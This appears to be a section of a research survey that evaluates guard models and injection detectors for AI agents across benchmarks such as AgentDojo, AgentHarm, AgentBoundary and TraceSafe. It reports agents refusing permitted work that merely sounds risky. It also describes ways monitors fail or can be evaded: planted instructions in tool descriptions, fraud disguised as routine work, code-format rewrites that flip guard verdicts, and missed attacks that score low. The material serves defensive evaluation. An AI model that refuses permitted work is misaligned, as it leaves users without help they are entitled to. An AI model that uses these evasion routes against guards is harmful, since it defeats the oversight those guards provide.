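The tags appear in the history of every unsafe step, but also in the history of 321 safe steps, because an agent may read a planted message and then carry on with its real task. The second rule therefore also requires a verb such as "send", "delete" or "update", which suggests that the call changes something. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose this rule after looking at the data, so its score partly reflects hindsight.

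The lookup from the first section, which gives each tool name its usual training label, beats TS-Guard when whole interactions are held out. The comparison favours the lookup, because it learned from other AgentDojo-Traj steps and TS-Guard trained on none, but it shows that a guard can score 0.9 on this split using only the tool name. Of the 51 tool names, 40 always have the same label, and these account for 776 of the 1,220 steps.

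With whole domains held out, 1,009 steps use a tool name that is absent from the lookup's training data. The lookup labels all of these safe, the more common training label, and so misses the 209 that are unsafe. On the 211 steps (17.3%) with familiar names, it blocks 201, including 64 of the 68 safe ones. Its F1 on these steps is 0.797, slightly below the 0.808 that blocking all 211 would give.

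However, a guardrail can still use the tags as a cue when domains are held out, because the tags precede the unsafe steps in all four domains. Removing this cue would require attacks written with a different template.

The lookup's collapse also doesn't predict how a real guard would do in a new domain. Unlike the lookup, a guard can read an unfamiliar tool's description and work out that the tool sends money.

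### High F1 scores on AgentHarm-Traj

On AgentHarm-Traj, the crude rule is the one from the first section that calls every step unsafe and has an F1 of 0.836. Several of the guards that Mou and colleagues tested barely beat this rule or do worse. The FPR and balanced accuracy of the guards in this table are calculated from their published accuracy and recall:

| Guard | F1 | Recall | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
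|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 0.902 | 97% | 46% | 0.754 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.864 | 81% | 18% | 0.817 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.863 | 85% | 31% | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.848 | 96% | 78% | 0.590 |
| Every step unsafe | 0.836 | 100% | 100% | 0.500 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 0.826 | 96% | 91% | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt | 0.802 | 90% | 88% | 0.509 |

TS-Guard ranks first by F1 but third by balanced accuracy, because it blocks nearly half of the safe steps. Llama Guard 3, which was made to judge conversations, has the best balanced accuracy. The strict labels help explain this, because they depend entirely on whether the user's request is harmful. On AgentDojo-Traj, where the requests are harmless and the attack is in the data, Llama Guard 3 catches only 22% of the unsafe steps.

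### Counting steps or counting interactions

TS-Guard's F1 of 0.902 also depends on counting every step equally. AgentHarm-Traj groups its steps into 197 interactions, 72 harmful and 125 harmless. Harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and harmless ones 1.65, so the harmful ones carry most of the weight in any average over steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated the scores giving each interaction the same total weight, so each step in an eight-step interaction counts one-eighth. F1 fell to 0.719, while balanced accuracy rose slightly.

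The published scores are enough to work out the approximate recall, FPR and precision behind this change:

| | Steps count equally | Interactions count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share | 72% | 37% |
| Recall | 97% | 97% |
| FPR | 46% | 42% |
| Precision | 84% | 57% |
| F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.754 | 0.776 |

TS-Guard's decisions are the same in both columns. Its recall doesn't change, and its FPR is slightly lower when interactions count equally. But harmless cases then make up 63% of the total weight instead of 28%, so false positives count for much more, and precision and F1 fall. If the FPR had stayed at 46%, F1 would have fallen a little further, to 0.70. Balanced accuracy isn't affected by the change in weight, so it rises with the lower FPR.

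When interactions are weighted equally, TS-Guard's F1 is lower, but its lead over the trivial rule of calling every step unsafe grows from 0.07 to 0.18. The trivial rule's F1 drops further, to 0.535.

*StepGuard* shows a similar effect from a different choice of cases. It reports an F1 of 0.764 for TS-Guard on 416 steps from AgentHarm, exactly the number left after dropping the 315 controversial steps. TS-Guard's accuracy on this nearly even mix was 76.2%, close to its balanced accuracy on all 731 steps. The two tests may also treat TS-Guard's middle rating differently, so the mix may not explain the whole difference in F1.

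Whether to count steps or interactions depends on the claim. A company should count steps if it wants to know how many tool calls a guard will misjudge, and interactions if it wants to know how many users' requests those errors will affect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also took the majority decision in each interaction, which gave an F1 of 0.714. The interaction-level results may be imperfect, because 57 of the 72 harmful interactions contain repeated step numbers and none of the harmless ones do. Some harmful "interactions" may therefore combine several recordings of the same request, which would exaggerate their length.

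### Guard decisions and the INFORMATION tags

To test whether guards' decisions correlate with the tags, Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often seven guards blocked two groups of safe steps in AgentDojo-Traj: those with the tags in their history and those without. One guard was TS-Guard, and the others were general models prompted with a description of the task.

| Guard | Safe steps blocked, with tags | Safe steps blocked, without tags | Difference (points) |
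|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.4% | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.2% | 0.7% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.4% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 1.1% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.0% | 0.0% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7 |
| TS-Guard | 9.7% | 6.0% | 3.6 |

All seven guards block more of the steps with tags than of the steps without them, and Haiku blocks about three-quarters of the tagged steps. This doesn't show that Haiku reacts to the tags, because the tagged steps also have a real attack in their history and differ from the others in their requests and tool calls. A guard that becomes more cautious after any injected instruction would give the same result without the tags.

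Mou and colleagues similarly observed that many guards block harmless calls once a planted message appears in the history. This can't explain all of the weaker guards' errors. GPT-4o blocked 540 of the 868 safe steps in AgentDojo-Traj, but only 321 safe steps have the tags, so at least 219 of its errors were on steps without them.

Another comparison suggests that TS-Guard doesn't rely on tool names alone. In AgentHarm-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in which the same tool call, with the same arguments, is safe in some contexts and unsafe in others. TS-Guard's average score was 0.92 in the unsafe contexts and 0.41 in the safe ones. It was higher in the unsafe contexts in 11 groups and equal in the other five. A guard that judged only the call would give the same score in both contexts, so TS-Guard must be using something else in the record, such as the user's request.

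### Changing only the tags or the names

For the last of the three questions, Demirkiran and Ernstberger edited the steps. They took 64 steps with the tags in their history, eight safe and eight unsafe from each domain, and fixed the selection before running any guard on the edited versions. Each step had five versions:

- the original
- a version in which the tags read "untrusted external content" instead of "information", with the enclosed message unchanged
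- a version in which every tool name is "tool" followed by a random-looking code, with the tool's description and arguments unchanged
- a version with both changes
- a placebo, which changes only the spacing of the data format around the step

The placebo is needed because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Any edit might therefore seem to change some decisions, and the placebo shows how much change to expect from an edit that has no meaning at all. For the same reason, they sent each version to the guard three times and mixed the versions together, so that a change in the service during the experiment would not affect one version more than another. The effect of an edit is

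Δ = average over the 64 steps of (share of calls blocked after the edit − share blocked before)

They chose Haiku for this test because it had by far the largest difference in the earlier comparison. Haiku blocked the unsafe steps in all 96 calls of every version, so the edits changed its results only on the safe steps. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Calls on safe steps blocked, of 96 | FPR | Δ over all 64 steps (points) |
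|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 53.1% | |
| Placebo | 48 | 50.0% | −1.56 |
| New tags | 35 | 36.5% | −8.33 |
| Coded tool names | 73 | 76.0% | +11.46 |
| Both changes | 46 | 47.9% | −2.60 |

After subtracting the placebo's effect, the new tags lowered blocking by 6.77 points (95% range 1.61 to 12.82) and the coded names raised it by 13.02 points (4.92 to 21.72). The ranges are wide because few steps changed. The new tags reduced blocking on six steps and increased it on none, while the coded names increased it on nine and reduced it on two. Both effects had the same direction in all three rounds of calls, but the new tags had no effect in the banking domain.

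Haiku's accuracy on the 64 steps was 73.4% with the original tags and tool names, 81.8% with the new tags and 62.0% with the coded names. These differences are large enough that how a benchmark's makers wrote their tags or named their tools could change how Haiku compares with another guard.

The other guards gave no comparable result. On the same 960 calls, the new tags changed GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate by 0.00 points, and the coded names raised it by 1.04. The ranges extend about three to four points either side of zero, so small effects remain possible. Luna had the second-largest difference in the earlier comparison, at 10.5 points. Since changing the tags had no measurable effect on Luna, that earlier difference probably reflects something else about the steps with tags, such as the attack itself.

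A compressed copy of TS-Guard, which always gives the same answer to the same input, changed its decision on 3 of 64 steps with the new tags and 3 of 63 with the coded names. GPT-5.5 changed its decision on three steps with the new tags and one with the coded names, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger called it only once per version. Its decision on one step also differed between two runs with identical inputs, so changes this small could be chance.

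### How far the edits isolate the cue

Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that the edits may have changed the meaning of the steps as well as their appearance. The new tags mark the enclosed message more clearly as coming from an untrusted source. This may have helped Haiku distinguish the attacker's message from what the agent was doing and so block fewer safe steps, which would be a sensible use of the information. The coded names remove information that a guard could reasonably use. A call to send_money is easier to assess than a call to a tool with a meaningless name, even with the same description, and blocking more when less is clear can be justified. Nobody unaware of the edits' purpose checked whether the original labels still applied.

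The experiment therefore shows that Haiku's decisions depend on how the benchmark presents these steps, but not that Haiku relies on a spurious shortcut. A more convincing test would replace tool names with equally informative ones, such as "transfer_funds" for "send_money", and have independent annotators confirm that nothing else had changed. The 64 steps are also not a random sample, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the rest of AgentDojo-Traj.

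A guard does not necessarily use a cue that predicts the labels. TS-Guard scores highly on the steps whose labels the tool-name lookup predicts well, yet changing the names has little effect on it.

### Training on harmless uses of the same tools

A developer can also weaken a cue by changing the training data. *StepGuard* describes a method that generates runs in groups of four. The first run contains an unsafe step. Two more are identical up to that step, but then the agent either refuses or continues safely. The fourth is a separate harmless task with the same tools. Because the same tools occur in safe and unsafe runs, a lookup of tool names would be much less useful on this data. For 15 sensitive tools, including payment services and a command line, the method also pairs each unsafe call with an authorised call to the same tool.

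Adding the harmless tasks while keeping the total number of training examples the same raised F1 on the 416 AgentHarm steps from 0.692 to 0.752. This is consistent with the guard having relied too much on tool names, but the gain could also come from seeing more varied harmless work. Renaming the tools would be a more direct test. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not run that test on StepGuard because they could not reproduce StepGuard's official set-up on their computer.

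*StepGuard* also tests its guard on 100 runs from an NVIDIA dataset that was not used to train it. People read each run in full and labelled it by what the agent did, and half of the 50 safe runs contained an attack that the agent did not carry out. StepGuard classified 82% of the 100 runs correctly, and TS-Guard 56%. TS-Guard's F1 of 0.436 implies that it caught only 17 of the 50 unsafe runs (34%), compared with 89% on AgentDojo-Traj. TS-Guard is made to judge single steps rather than whole runs, so its poor result can't be attributed to shortcuts alone.

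## New tool formats, new policies and look-alike tool calls

A prompt usually contains most of what a guard needs to judge it, but a tool call often doesn't. Adding a $50,000 invoice to a budget log could be ordinary bookkeeping, a test with invented data or fraud. Which it is depends on what the user asked for, whether the log is the real one and what the company's rules allow. Some of these facts may emerge only while the agent works, for example when it opens the log. A guard that judges tool calls can therefore fail on new data when an authorised call looks like a harmful one, when a familiar action arrives in an unfamiliar format, or when the company has rules that are new to the guard.

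### One invoice in four versions

The invoice task comes from AgentBoundary, where Yang and colleagues wrote four versions of it with the same supplier, amount, log and general workflow:

| Version | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permitted work (easy-benign) | Add a mock invoice for internal testing and save the log in a sandbox, an isolated test environment |
| Permitted work that looks risky (hard-benign) | "Inject a fabricated invoice" and quarantine the "manipulated" log in a sandbox for stress-testing |
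| Forbidden work that looks routine (covert-malicious) | Prepare for an audit by adding the latest invoice with an "adjusted amount", and upload the log to the company's financial system |
| Openly harmful work (harmful-source) | Add a falsified invoice with an inflated amount and upload the log to mislead auditors |

A language model generated each set of four versions, starting from the openly harmful task. It disguised that task as routine work without changing what the agent would do. It also wrote a safe version, then made the fourth by adding alarming words to the safe one without changing the actions. A checking step reviewed the four versions together and sent faulty ones back.

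A guard that reacts to words would block the permitted one of the two middle versions and allow the forbidden one. The permitted task contains "inject" and "fabricated", much like the trigger words in NotInject, while the forbidden task mentions audits and reviews. To get both right, the guard has to recognize that the permitted task's log stays in a test environment, while the forbidden task's log changes the company's real accounts.

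The forbidden label is easier to accept when the openly harmful version is next to it. On its own, the request could come from an accountant with a good reason to adjust an invoice. The annotators who confirmed the contrast in 98.0% of their checks saw all four versions together with their names, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a blind reading.

### How agents handle permitted work that looks risky

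Yang and colleagues ran 14 models and three agent programs on 1,000 of these sets. A language model scored each run on how well the agent handled the task and how risky its tool calls were. The agents ran without a guard, so the results reflect their own decisions. The middle column is calculated from the published totals, assuming each version had the same number of scored runs. It counts a safe refusal of a forbidden task as correct.

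| Agent | Risky-looking permitted tasks, completed | Other three versions, handled correctly | Routine-looking forbidden tasks, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 91% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 78% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 84% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 38% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 2% | 78.7% |

The totals also show that Opus must have completed at least 81% of the ordinary permitted tasks, even if it handled every forbidden task correctly. That is about twice its rate on the permitted tasks that look risky.

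Refusal probably explains most of this difference. The uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the risky-looking tasks, so a model of that size can do most of them, but it also acted unsafely on a third of the forbidden tasks that looked routine. SmolLM3-3B failed at nearly everything. It was counted as safe on 78.7% of the forbidden tasks, but that may only mean it couldn't carry them out.

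The decimals in the completion rates overstate their precision. When two people scored the same run for helpfulness on a four-point scale, their scores were within one point only 68.2% of the time. One point can decide whether a run passes, so a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

A guard can stop a bad tool call, but it can't make an agent attempt work that the agent has already refused. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a model that rewrites the agent's reasoning before the agent chooses its next action. Across ten configurations, the model raised completion of permitted tasks that look risky by 18.2 points on average, and safety on forbidden tasks that look routine by 5.4 points.

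The trained rewriter raised GPT-5.5's completion rate from 28.7% to 57.8% and kept safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks at 99.5%. An untrained rewriter raised completion to 46.7%, but safety on those tasks fell to 87.6%. Across all four versions, safety with the trained rewriter fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so GPT-5.5 must have been less safe on some of the other versions.

The rewriter's training tasks came from separate sets of four, but these were built on the same principle as the test sets, so the test doesn't show how well the rewriter handles tasks constructed differently. It could have the same weakness as the detectors retrained on curated hard negatives in PIDS-Bench, and help little with permission problems that arise in real work.

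### Guards and harmless steps in sensitive tasks

In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how often each guard blocked harmless steps in the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench before they changed any formats. AgentHarm pairs its harmful tasks with harmless counterparts, so many of its harmless steps are natural hard negatives.

| Guard | Harmless AgentDojo steps blocked | Harmless AgentHarm steps blocked |
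|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 17% |
| StepGuard | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 28% |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | 46% |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 77% |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 88% |

All of these eight guards except Llama 4 Maverick did worse on the AgentHarm steps. The two sets also contain different kinds of attack, so the resemblance between harmless and harmful tasks may not be the only cause of the increase.

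StepGuard blocked 32% of the harmless AgentHarm steps even though its training data included harmless uses of the same tools. After the first stage of training, the guard was much less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones. To keep it from blocking too much, its makers gave more weight in the next stage to whichever class had the lower accuracy. *StepGuard* reports that this reduced the difference in accuracy to 8.0 points, from 13.0 with the standard version of the same training method. Agents protected by the guard completed up to 6.7 points more of their tasks, and attacks succeeded only 0.3 points more often.

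In live tests on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the rate of successful attacks by 77.3% and the rate of completed tasks by only 2.8 points. But StepGuard rarely blocks harmless steps on AgentDojo. It would probably reduce task completion more for an agent that mostly handles tasks like the harmless ones in AgentHarm.

### The same call as Python or a shell command

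Many coding agents act mostly through one or two general tools that run code, so a guard receives a string of code instead of a named tool with separate arguments. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether this matters by rewriting each step in two ways. For example, a call to reserve_hotel became a line of Python passed to execute_python in one version and a "reserve-hotel" command passed to execute_bash in the other. They left the agent's stated reasoning unchanged.

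The program could convert the arguments in 6,764 of 7,182 steps, and reversing the conversion restored the original arguments in all of them. Demirkiran and Ernstberger again compared the results with placebo edits. One placebo added spaces, and the other added the new tool's definition to the tool list without using the tool.

The table gives the results on AgentDojo. "Verdicts changed" is the share of steps on which the guard's decision changed, minus the share that changed under the placebo.

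| Guard | Verdicts changed, Python (points) | Verdicts changed, shell (points) | FPR, original format | Change in FPR, shell (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 9.7 | 43.1 | 16% | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 10.8 | 18.8 | 63% | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 14.4 | 22.5 | 40% | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 5.1 | 15.6 | 8% | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8% | +2.5 |
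| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 | 2.6 | 28% | +1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 34% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1% | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 35% | −0.8 |

The first five are specialised agent guards, and the others are general models with a prompt. Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more harmless steps in the shell format, with AgentDoG blocking about 93% of them. The general models' error rates changed little, although some, such as Qwen's, were already high.

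TS-Guard is the clearest failure, because the other three unstable guards are meant to judge whole runs or plans rather than single steps. It blocked 196 harmless steps that it had allowed in the original format, and its FPR rose from 7.8% to 29%. Recall also rose, by 6.6 points, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829. Demirkiran and Ernstberger interpret this as TS-Guard losing its ability to distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones, but a guard that had only become more likely to block could show the same changes.

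The new shell format raised TS-Guard's FPR by 37.8 points even on steps from Agent Security Bench, which supplied most of the guard's training data. A developer who tested the guard only on new tasks from that benchmark, in the original format, would not have found this problem.

Training on structured calls isn't enough to explain the failures either. StepGuard comes from the same research group as TS-Guard and was also trained on structured calls, yet its error rates hardly changed. It was trained on matched safe and unsafe runs, which may have taught it to respond to what a call does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they can't identify which property matters from only five specialised guards.

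A parser of about forty lines completely fixes the problem for the formats tested. It converts the Python or shell string back into the original call before the guard sees it, so the guard returns its original verdict. But real agents write code that is much harder to convert. A script might build a file name from several variables, or download another program and run it, and no simple parser could reduce that to one named tool and its arguments.

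### What guards take from the agent's own explanation

Each step in these tests includes a short "thought" explaining what the agent is about to do. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also removed this text while keeping the tool call unchanged. On AgentDojo, this lowered the share of harmless steps that Claude Sonnet 5 blocked by 3.2 points, apparently because the agent's thoughts had repeated the attacker's instruction. AgentDoG's share rose by 11.9 points. StepGuard's verdicts didn't change beyond the placebo level.

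They also gave Gemini the steps without the user's request. On AgentDojo, it still caught 98% of unsafe steps and blocked 1% of harmless ones. The planted instruction in the history was enough to identify the unsafe steps. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a guard checks a call against what the user authorised, as it would need to for the agent told to "clean up old branches".

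On AgentHarm, where the user's intention matters more, withholding the user's request lowered Gemini's recall from 83% to 76%. Removing the agent's thought as well lowered it by another 4.4 points, but removing the thought had no effect on recall when Gemini could see the request. Gemini apparently used the thought to infer what the user had asked for. The thought is a poor substitute for the request, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction or misunderstood the user may describe its action as authorised.

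### New log formats and new policies

*ToolRosetta* changes one call at a time, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests guards on whole benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. It calls a test "schema-unseen" if the record of the agent's work has a layout that was not in the training data, and "policy-unseen" if the right answer depends on rules supplied with the case. The schema test is ATBench, a collection of long agent runs, and the policy tests are PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench.

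The specialised guards did well mainly on the kind of test they were made for. AgentDoG was strongest on ATBench but weaker when policies were supplied. PolicyGuard did well on PolicyGuardBench but failed on ATBench. These leads partly reflect who made the tests, because PolicyGuard and PolicyGuardBench come from the same paper, and AgentDoG and ATBench share several authors.

*StepGuard* shows how much the order can change. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of whole runs and two of single steps.

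| Guard | ATBench (runs) | R-Judge (runs) | AgentDojo (steps) | AgentHarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 71.2% | 89.2% | 95.7% | 73.8% |
| AgentDoG | 61.9% | 88.7% | 53.7% | 51.2% |
| ShieldAgent | 64.6% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 56.4% |
| TS-Guard | 56.6% | 78.6% | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.9% | 48.4% | 73.0% | 82.2% |

Llama Guard 3 ranks first on the AgentHarm steps and last on both sets of runs. AgentDoG nearly matches StepGuard on R-Judge, but on the AgentDojo steps it scores below the 71% that a guard would get by allowing everything. StepGuard has the best results overall, but its makers ran the comparison. They also used ATBench's scheme to choose the tools and risks in StepGuard's training data, so ATBench is not a fully held-out test for it.

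Pham and colleagues tried to make one small guard work across all these formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each one in several views, such as a prompt, a reply, a conversation, a record of one agent's work and a record of several agents working together. A case about leaking private data might appear as a request in one view and as a tool call in another.

They then continued training Qwen3Guard's 0.6-billion-parameter version with three goals. The guard had to classify each view correctly and form similar internal representations of views that show the same case with the same label. Its confidence in a verdict also had to match the average probability it gave the correct label on the other views of the case. The training penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a company can send uncertain cases to a person for review.

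The resulting guard, UniGuard-0.6B, improved on its starting model by 56.6 F1 points on ATBench, 60.5 on PolicyGuardBench and 18.3 on DynaBench. On ordinary prompts and replies, F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between a guard's confidence and how often it is right, fell by 35.4 points across the three new benchmarks. Every public guard in the comparison had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of these benchmarks.

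The gains are less impressive than they look, both because Pham and colleagues are testing their own model and because they started from a guard for chat messages, which is a weak baseline for agent runs. *StepGuard* reports an F1 of just 0.073 on ATBench for even the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The accuracy and F1 figures there imply that between 42% and 49% of the runs are unsafe, so a guard that blocked every run would have an F1 of about 0.59 to 0.65. The best guard in that comparison reached 0.712. A chat guard could therefore raise its F1 by more than 50 points by blocking most runs, even if it hadn't learned to tell safe runs from unsafe ones. Recall and false-positive rate (FPR) would show whether it had.

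The design also can't separate the effect of format from that of content, because ATBench has new tasks and risks as well as a new layout. *ToolRosetta*, by contrast, kept the action the same. An equivalent test for policies would change only the rules. A guard could get a high average F1 on new policies even if it mostly applies its old criteria for what is unsafe.

### Skill at reading structured data

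Some guards may fail on agent records because they have trouble reading them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *TraceSafe* with 13 general models and seven specialised guards. They collected runs in which agents had used tools correctly, then used a program to insert a fault into one step. In one example, a weather tool's description includes an added instruction to forward the user's e-mail to an attacker. In another, the agent passes a secret access key to a tool that doesn't need it. The test includes about 90 runs for each of 12 fault types and uses the unedited runs as harmless cases.

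When Chen and colleagues asked only whether a run was safe, most systems leaned heavily towards either "safe" or "unsafe". GPT-5 mini caught 92% of the faulty runs, averaged over the 12 types, but allowed only 17% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 allowed 98% of the harmless runs and caught about 14% of the faulty ones. Both systems had a balanced accuracy not far above 50%.

Changing the question helped some models far more than switching to a larger model. Qwen3-14B allowed only 14% of the harmless runs when it had to answer safe or unsafe. When it could choose between "benign" and four named kinds of fault, it allowed 84% and still identified the right kind of fault in 83% of the faulty runs. GPT-5 mini did worse with the new question. It allowed 88% of the harmless runs but identified the right kind of fault in only about 10% of the faulty ones. Results from one wording may therefore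 not hold for another.

Chen and colleagues found that the systems' TraceSafe scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with scores on a test of spotting errors in text written from structured data, 0.63 with scores on a programming benchmark and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. They conclude that the main obstacle is reading structured data, and that ordinary safety training does little to help.

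The evidence for this is suggestive. Even if the calculation includes all 20 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the jailbreak correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.48, so a moderate link remains possible. The choice of faults also favours the conclusion, because seven of the 12 types are errors such as invented tool names, missing data types or contradictory tool descriptions, and finding those largely requires careful reading of structured data. The correlation could be lower on a benchmark containing only attacks and unauthorised actions.

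The shell results only partly fit the explanation. General models whose training included code handled shell commands well, and TS-Guard did not. But StepGuard, with only 4 billion parameters, did as well as most of the much larger models. How its training data was built may have mattered as much as general skill with code.

### Which changes the guards withstood

A change of format alone is the easiest of these changes for guards to handle. StepGuard and most of the general models kept nearly the same error rates when a call became Python or a shell command, and a parser can protect the other guards from simple rewrites. Guards have more trouble with harmless steps in sensitive tasks. StepGuard and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the most stable guards under the new formats, yet they blocked 32% and 17% of the harmless AgentHarm steps, so a format test can't replace a test with hard negatives.

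Guard performance remains least certain on unfamiliar policies. The specialised guards' strengths on one kind of benchmark did not transfer to another, and the evidence that training on several views solves this comes from the makers of one guard. A company with its own rules would need to test a guard on pairs of cases that differ only in what those rules permit.

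## Thresholds and guard versions chosen on one set and used on another

A guard's threshold that a developer sets on one set of cases can stop working on another, even if the guard still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. A similar problem arises when a developer picks the best of several versions of a guard, because that version may have scored highest only on the particular cases used to compare them.

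### The same ranking with a different false-positive rate

Suppose a guard scores cases from 0 to 100. Ten harmless cases score 21, 23, 25, 30, 35, 41, 43, 45, 48 and 62, and five harmful cases score 55, 65, 70, 75 and 78. With a threshold of 60, the guard blocks one harmless case and four harmful ones. The harmful case scores higher in 49 of the 50 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless case (the exception is 55 against 62), so the AUC is 0.98.

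Now suppose that similar cases from a new source all score 20 points higher, or all score 20 points lower:

| Scores | AUC | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 10% | 80% |
| 20 points higher | 0.98 | 50% | 100% |
| 20 points lower | 0.98 | 0% | 0% |

AUC depends only on the order of the cases, which hasn't changed. Moving the threshold by the same 20 points would restore the original error rates, though real shifts are rarely this uniform.

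*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found errors in both directions. It tested three ready-made injection detectors (ProtectAI v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2) and Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, with a prompt asking whether a text contains an injection. Biswas set each guard's threshold to block 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in the Deepset collection, then kept that threshold for data from other sources. One source was a public set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Another was BIPIA, whose e-mails and tables Biswas used with and without an instruction added at the end. Some of these instructions hijack the model's output, for example by making it answer in code or another language.

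| Guard | Test data | AUC | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Deepset | 0.942 | 1.0% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Jailbreaks | 0.993 | 16.6% | 99.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | BIPIA hijacks | 0.625 | 14.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Deepset | 0.960 | 1.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks | 0.961 | 8.8% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BIPIA hijacks | 0.909 | 0.1% | 19.5% |
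| ProtectAI v2 | Deepset | 0.882 | 1.0% | 45.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Jailbreaks | 0.986 | 1.3% | 86.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | BIPIA hijacks | 0.424 | 39.7% | 30.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 ranked examples more accurately in the jailbreak data than in the Deepset data, but its false positive rate on the jailbreak data was 16.6% instead of 1%. Qwen had the opposite problem on the hijacks. Its threshold was too high, so it blocked almost no harmless documents but missed four out of five attacks.

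A new threshold helps only if the scores still separate attacks from harmless documents. When Biswas re-set the thresholds to give a 1% FPR on the BIPIA documents, recall on the hijacks fell to 4.0% for Prompt Guard 2 and 0.7% for ProtectAI v2. The scores of attacks and harmless documents overlapped too much for a new threshold to help, and the PIDS-Bench threshold sweep showed a similar problem.

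Biswas attributes Qwen's low recall on the hijacks entirely to the threshold, because its AUC was still 0.909. That may be too optimistic, since Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.894 on another group of BIPIA attacks, which insert scams and misinformation, but caught only 31.7% of them with its threshold reset to give a 1% false positive rate. Biswas doesn't report Qwen's recall at a threshold reset this way.

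Scores shift partly because of the text around an attack. ProtectAI v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. To check whether length was the cause, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. The scores averaged 0.007 with the coherent text and 0.600 with the padding, so length can't explain the drop.

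The thresholds are also imprecise. With 399 harmless prompts, about four determine the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. The prompts all come from one collection, so Biswas suggests repeating the test with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

### Calibration and confident misses

A guard's scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases with a score near 0.8 are harmful. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the cases into bins by score and averages the mismatch over the bins:

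ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) × |average score in b − share of harmful cases in b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total.

When attacks are rare, a guard can miss them and still have a low expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose 50 out of 1,000 e-mails contain an attack and a guard gives every e-mail a score of 0.01. All the e-mails fall into one bin, where the average score is 0.01 and the harmful share is 0.05. The ECE is only 0.04, even though the guard can't distinguish attacks from harmless e-mails. Biswas proves that m missed attacks with scores near zero add at most m/N to the ECE, where N is the total number of cases.

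Biswas therefore also calculated the ECE for attacks alone, which is 1 minus their average score. For Prompt Guard 2 (86M) on the scams and misinformation, the ordinary ECE was 0.062 and the ECE for attacks alone was 0.907. Attacks make up 7.2% of that set, so a guard that gave every case a score of zero would have an ordinary ECE of 0.072, only 0.010 higher.

A guard can give attacks low scores and still catch them if its threshold is low enough. Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of the scams and misinformation with a threshold of only 0.004. Their average score was 0.093, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught fewer than one in five.

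The attacks that the detectors missed received very low scores. Biswas measures confidence in these misses as the average of 1 minus the score, which was between 0.990 and 0.999 for the three detectors and 1.000 for Qwen. The detectors' values are high largely because their thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, and any missed attack had to score below the threshold. But the missed attacks' average scores, about 0.001 to 0.007, were also two to thirty times lower than the threshold. A company that sends only borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss most of these attacks.

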